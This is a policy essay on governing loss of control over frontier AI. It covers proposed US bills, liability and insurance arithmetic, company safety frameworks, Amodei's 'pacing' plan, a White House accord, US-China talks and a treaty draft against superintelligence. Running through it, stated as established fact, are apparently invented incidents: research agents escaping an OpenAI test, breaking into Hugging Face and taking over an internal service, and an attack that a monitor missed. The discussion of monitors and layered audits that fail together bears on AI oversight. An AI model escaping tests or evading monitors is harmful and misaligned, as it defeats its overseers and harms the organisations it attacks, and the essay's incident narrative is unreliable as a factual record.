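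Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether it would apply to such a case. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exclusion arguably stopped applying once the agents escaped the test, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Congress could settle this by adding that the exclusion ends when a system leaves the test environment. The bill would also have to cover internal models to apply to the research model.

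The FRONTIER Act would be better suited to this danger. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, without waiting for harm to occur, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). A verification organisation that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. The company could challenge the order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it.

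The threshold is high, though. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property. An official in early July 2026 would have known that agents had taken over an internal service at OpenAI, but might not have thought this met the threshold.

Neither bill is law. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, and MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Republican Brett Guthrie also supports requiring a kill switch. The FRONTIER Act would originally have stopped states from adding their own safety duties. According to a summary released on 19 November, the bill would now let stronger state laws survive, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says the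 full text has not appeared. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to make the timing of any law uncertain.

### Why a firm might refuse a worthwhile precaution

Governments could also leave the choice of precautions to developers and make them pay for harm they cause. Under negligence rules, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

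Suppose a precaution costs $20 billion and cuts the chance of a $50 trillion disaster by half a percentage point. Its expected benefit to society is

0.005 × $50 trillion = $250 billion

Society should clearly want the developer to take it. But if the developer has $1 trillion in assets, it cannot pay more than that, whatever a court orders. Under strict liability, the precaution saves it only

0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion

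The developer would therefore have to spend $20 billion to save $5 billion, so it declines. It can do this without malice, and its shareholders might object if it spent the money.

Negligence rules can work better here, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the disaster happens. If a precaution cuts the risk of a $1 trillion loss from 3% to 2.5%, taking it spares the developer the full 3% risk, an expected loss of $30 billion. That is more than the precaution costs, so the developer takes it. If the precaution cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%, the developer would save only $10 billion, which is less than the cost, so it declines. A court would also have to know what reasonable care was, which is a serious difficulty for loss of control because experts disagree about which precautions work, and the worst disasters might leave nobody to sue.

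Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, so nobody has to argue about whether it did. A developer that had to compensate every organisation its agents broke into would have more reason to check that its tests were cut off from the internet. Strict liability suits smaller harms, which a company can pay for in full, but it works less well when the possible harm exceeds what the developer owns.

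### Insurance and licences

Compulsory insurance would put more money at stake. In the example, the precaution pays for itself only if the developer and its insurer together stand to lose at least $4 trillion, since 0.5% of that is $20 billion. The developer has $1 trillion, so it would need $3 trillion of cover, and its insurer would have to cut the premium by $15 billion for taking the precaution. Private insurers could hardly promise to pay $3 trillion. A smaller policy would still be useful if it led insurers to inspect developers and charge careless ones more, but insurers would have to rely on the same imperfect tests as everyone else.

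A licence, by contrast, requires the developer to take precautions before it trains or uses the model, so the developer's wealth makes no difference. But the licensing authority has to know which precautions to require. Until somebody knows that, the authority can only refuse permission or demand more research.

The United States has no such system for frontier models. A June 2026 executive order on frontier AI sets up voluntary government access to models before release, and specifies that this does not authorise mandatory licensing. The proposed fines might also be too small to make a developer take an expensive precaution. A developer that defied an order under the FRONTIER Act could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation. One violation would cost at most about $3.7 billion a year, much less than the $20 billion precaution. Executives would probably worry more about the threat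 of prison for wilful violations.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

For now, the decision to stop a frontier system rests mostly on the developers' own safety frameworks. Google DeepMind says in its framework that it will withhold a model from release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but the framework has no procedure for a model that is already running. OpenAI says in its own that it will halt further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified strong enough safeguards. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 calls for internal controls and audits at companies, but does not mention halting a system.

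In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so it had to decide what its promise meant. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and moved the model into isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, and stricter than OpenAI's handling of its July tests, but it was much less than a halt, because development continued. Outside testers have also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents.

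Companies can also loosen their frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 version allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The July 2026 version describes three scenarios for what competitors might be doing, and Anthropic promises to delay development as needed in only two of them.

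One argument for such exceptions is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But they also weaken a company's precautions when competition is strongest. The FRONTIER Act would have the government set minimum requirements for these frameworks, and would give developers 30 days to publish their reasons after making a major change to their own.

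## Can an agreement among a few companies or governments prevent loss of control?

A frontier developer that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, so an obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. In the second half of 2026, employees of the leading companies asked for help coordinating a slowdown, six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety checks, and the American and Chinese governments began talks. None of these steps limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Researchers have drafted a treaty that would, but no government has adopted it.

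### The employees' statement

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ..." AI development, especially once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

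The signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief scientist), and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later recorded 1,324.

They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them, and did not want a pause.

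Experts explained the statement to Nolan by saying that no company can slow down alone, though the statement itself does not include that claim. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation in similar terms. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, so an agreement works only if somebody punishes those who break it. In a trust dilemma of the kind Katzke and Futerman describe, it might be enough to have inspectors who could show each company that the others were holding back.

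Companies can slow down a little by themselves. After its security incidents, OpenAI temporarily slowed the growth of its models and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same. But these delays were limited, and a company that stopped for a year would risk much more.

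### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and that this development could outpace people's ability to understand and control the new systems. His second was that agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6–12 months a group of such agents might take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

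His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that the evaluators can publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, but that the company can black out passages that are sensitive for security, legal or business reasons. Business reasons could cover a great deal, so the evaluators' freedom to publish depends heavily on how Anthropic uses this exception.

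Competition law is an obstacle to the second step, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, because laws take time, he wants companies to work on common standards in the meantime. He is sceptical about the third step.

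When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive people or act coherently as agents, and he compares using them to study such behavior to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

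Most of his rivals responded warmly. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his suggestion that companies review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the plan to his proposal for an industry standards body. Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported slowing down enough to get alignment right but warned against concentrating oversight in a few companies.

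These replies show that a few leaders can agree on the need for restraint. But the replies were easy to give, since agreeing to "pace the frontier" doesn't commit anyone to a particular pace.

In November, Amodei proposed turning the idea into law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader measures to pace development. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

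### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives, representing Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The Accord has four layers of controls, and the White House announced deadlines for them in December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

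| Layer | What it should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
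| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees the Accord as a lighter approach than the June order on government access to models (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

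The Accord could help companies notice problems. At OpenAI, separate teams saw parts of the problem between May and July, but nobody put them together. A board committee that heard from the control staff, an internal checking team and an outside auditor would have had a better chance of seeing the whole problem. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. If one company described a failure at a meeting, the others might search their own records, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure.

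Many developers are outside the Accord, including every Chinese one. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that executives from Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Meta and OpenAI have published some models' weights, but Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which produce most of the best open-weight models, have made no promise under the Accord, and neither has anybody who downloads such a model and trains it further.

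A harder problem arises inside the six companies. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but a control can operate as intended and still miss a fault that nobody expected. For example, one type of monitor at Anthropic would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, even though an auditor could have confirmed that it was running and reading the right transcripts.

Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the controls, the internal team and the auditor each miss a certain kind of fault 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if the team and the auditor rely on the same monitor as the controls, all three miss it 20% of the time.

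The Accord does not name a common auditor or require one method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. This makes the audits hard to compare and lets a company choose an easy one. But it also lets auditors test for different things, which a single standard might discourage. A sensible compromise would be to require the same minimum tests in every audit and have each auditor add some of its own, without telling the developer in advance what they are.

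### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) both report these commitments.

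The channel could be valuable after an AI system has escaped control. If an American company's agents attacked Chinese networks, the Chinese government might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the company would first have to know what its agents had done, and OpenAI took a week to connect its own tests with the attack on Hugging Face.

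The United States and China have made less progress on prevention. Just after the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about them or about when negotiations would happen.

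Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). This would keep governments from deliberately handing over some of their most dangerous decisions to AI. It would not have affected OpenAI's agents, which were in a civilian company's test. Bessent's earlier plan for the dialogue is more relevant to developers. He expected both sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, HeadTopics, 2026).

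China says that AI must remain under human control and that China and the United States share responsibility for this. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen, he told Trump that they should work together to prevent security risks from AI, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). These statements support cooperation in general but do not commit China to limiting its training runs or admitting foreign inspectors.

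Chinese state media have been hostile to Amodei's version of a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, calling it an attempt to restrain China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the complaint has some basis. Amodei wants American companies to slow down only as far as their lead allows, and to protect that lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

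Washington is following a similar policy. It announced tighter limits on Chinese companies' access to overseas chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said Beijing was prepared to respond to further restrictions with its own. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. China might accept talks and warnings on those terms, but it has less reason to accept a limit that would keep it permanently behind the United States.

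### How much time a lead can buy

There is a simple limit on what American companies can gain by slowing down without China. Suppose they are L months ahead and slow to a fraction r of their normal speed, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies catch up after

t = L / (1 − r)

months. With a lead of eight months, which was CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and development at half speed, this takes 16 months. In that time the American companies make eight months' worth of progress, so they have gained eight extra months for safety work. At three-quarters speed, they would stay ahead for 32 months and make 24 months' worth of progress, which again gives them eight extra months. Whatever speed they choose, the extra time equals the lead.

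Amodei hopes for a year or two of extra time. Most estimates put the gap between the best closed and open-weight models at four to ten months, so American restraint alone would probably not provide that much. Trump put the American lead at a year or more. If Trump were right, that would be enough for the lower end of Amodei's range.

The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic if Chinese developers make progress partly by copying American models, because slower American progress would then slow them too. Chip controls could also lengthen the American lead, but they might make Beijing less willing to join a common slowdown, which is the only way to gain more time than the lead allows. Amodei's second and third steps therefore conflict, at least as long as the second depends on keeping China behind.

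### A treaty against building superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) avoid this problem by proposing that the United States and China stop together. MIRI, an American nonprofit, has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The draft treaty would keep current, safe uses of AI available but forbid developing superintelligence until this could be done without that danger.

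The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and allows those between 10²² and 10²⁴ only if the developer declares them and accepts monitoring. This is far stricter than pacing. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the permitted maximum, and that training Grok 4 took about 500 times the maximum. The draft also sets a lower cap on further training of existing models, since developers could otherwise keep improving them.

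To enforce these limits, governments would keep track of AI chips. Anybody with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how it was being used. If an H100 achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, as assumed earlier, 16 of them would need about five years to perform the 10²⁴ operations at which the ban begins. A small company or university could therefore own useful hardware without much chance of secretly training a forbidden model.

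Governments would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They would look for violations through short-notice inspections, intelligence gathering and reports from whistleblowers. A country that broke the rules, even one that had never joined the treaty, could face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force.

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, that governments do not yet have the political will for it, and that better training methods could make it less effective. They thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but AI has advanced for more than a year since then. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, a long halt would also delay those cures. Scher and colleagues still prefer these drawbacks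 to the danger of continuing the race.

David Krueger, who objected to the word "accident", wants something similar. He told The Indian Express that regulation is not enough and called for an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development.

### Hidden chips and unseen research

The most practical objection to such a treaty is that parties could cheat. An inspector who accounted for 99.9% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 would still have missed the equivalent of 1,743 H100s. At the same assumed speed, these chips would exceed the ban's training limit in about 17 days and could repeat Kimi K2.5's training run in a little over three months.

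They would need about 23 years to repeat Grok 4's training. Inspectors could therefore miss some chips and still prevent a secret project from training at the frontier, but only if training does not become much more efficient. Another elevenfold gain in efficiency, like Kimi K2.5's over GPT-5, would cut the 23 years to about two, and training does keep getting much more efficient. The draft limits research to prevent such gains, but these limits are probably the weakest part of the plan, because a better algorithm can be sent in an email.

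A rule against research could also discourage the scientists whom inspectors most need from explaining how an old project worked, because they may fear prosecution for it. The treaty would need to protect those who come forward, and even then it could only make secret progress slower and riskier. That may deter a company with shareholders, but a state that thinks superintelligence would guarantee its security might still take the risk.

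The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes are a better check on a milder agreement among companies than counting chips. An evaluator with an office and a company laptop can see whether a developer went ahead with a training run it had promised to delay. This could be enough in a trust dilemma, where each company prefers to hold back as long as the others do. If racing remains profitable even when everyone else holds back, someone must also penalize companies that break the agreement, and the only penalty under the Accord is embarrassment.

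### Who sets the pace

The suspicion of regulatory capture raised in the dispute over open weights also applies to a slowdown, since the companies asking for it are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sharpens this objection by noting that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, in his view, winning the AI race when Amodei published his plan. He agrees that an unrestrained commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the companies in it regulate themselves.

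This objection is a good one against the Accord, under which companies choose their auditors and write the standards together. It is weaker against slowing down in general, since a warning may be correct even if the people giving it stand to gain. One way to tell whether a rule serves safety or protects established companies is to ask whom it burdens most. A limit on the largest training runs mainly affects OpenAI, Anthropic and companies of similar size. An expensive audit required of every developer is hardest on newcomers, who have less money to pay for it. A government could exempt small developers from the audit unless their models are among the most capable.

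Another worry is that the treaty would give officials power to inspect private facilities, forbid lines of research and punish countries that never agreed to it. A government could call a political opponent's research dangerous, or misuse what inspectors learn about a competitor. Mistaken intelligence about a secret data centre could lead to an attack on it.

If the United States and China monitored each other, this would limit some of this abuse, since neither would want the other to control the inspectors. But it would do little to protect everyone else if the two agreed to exempt themselves. A complete halt would be better in this respect than letting a few licensed projects continue, because nobody would gain exclusive access to much stronger AI, except a government that already had an advanced model in secret.

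### Delay and knowledge

Any of these agreements could be used to delay dangerous systems or to build them more safely. Delay is easier because it requires only that everyone able to build a system capable of taking over complies with the agreement. If nobody trains such a system, nobody can lose control of it, even if researchers never learn how to align one.

An agreement to build AI carefully depends on someone knowing how to do that. Amodei thinks the right choices about how to train, inspect and test AI can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei mostly asserts this. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks the standards Anthropic encourages others to match are still far too low, and that its success encourages them to race towards superintelligence as well.

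The value of a slowdown depends more on what would cause loss of control than on anyone's motives. If the cause is mainly rushed tests and unread alerts, even a few extra months and an attentive auditor could prevent much of it. But if developers don't know how to give a powerful system the right aims, extra time helps only if researchers discover how.

Suppose researchers have a 20% chance each year of finding a reliable method. One extra year gives them an additional 20% chance to find it, and two extra years give them 36%. If the method requires experiments on systems that the agreement forbids, or if companies use the time to work on products instead, the gain could be close to zero. Amodei is right that current models give researchers plenty to study, so a limit on new training runs need not stop this work. Governments could also require companies to devote to this research some of the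 computing power that a slowdown frees.

Even if a halt succeeded, officials would eventually have to decide whether it was safe to continue, because the MIRI draft is meant to last until superintelligence no longer poses these dangers. If the methods for testing AI had not improved by then, they would have little better evidence than developers have today.
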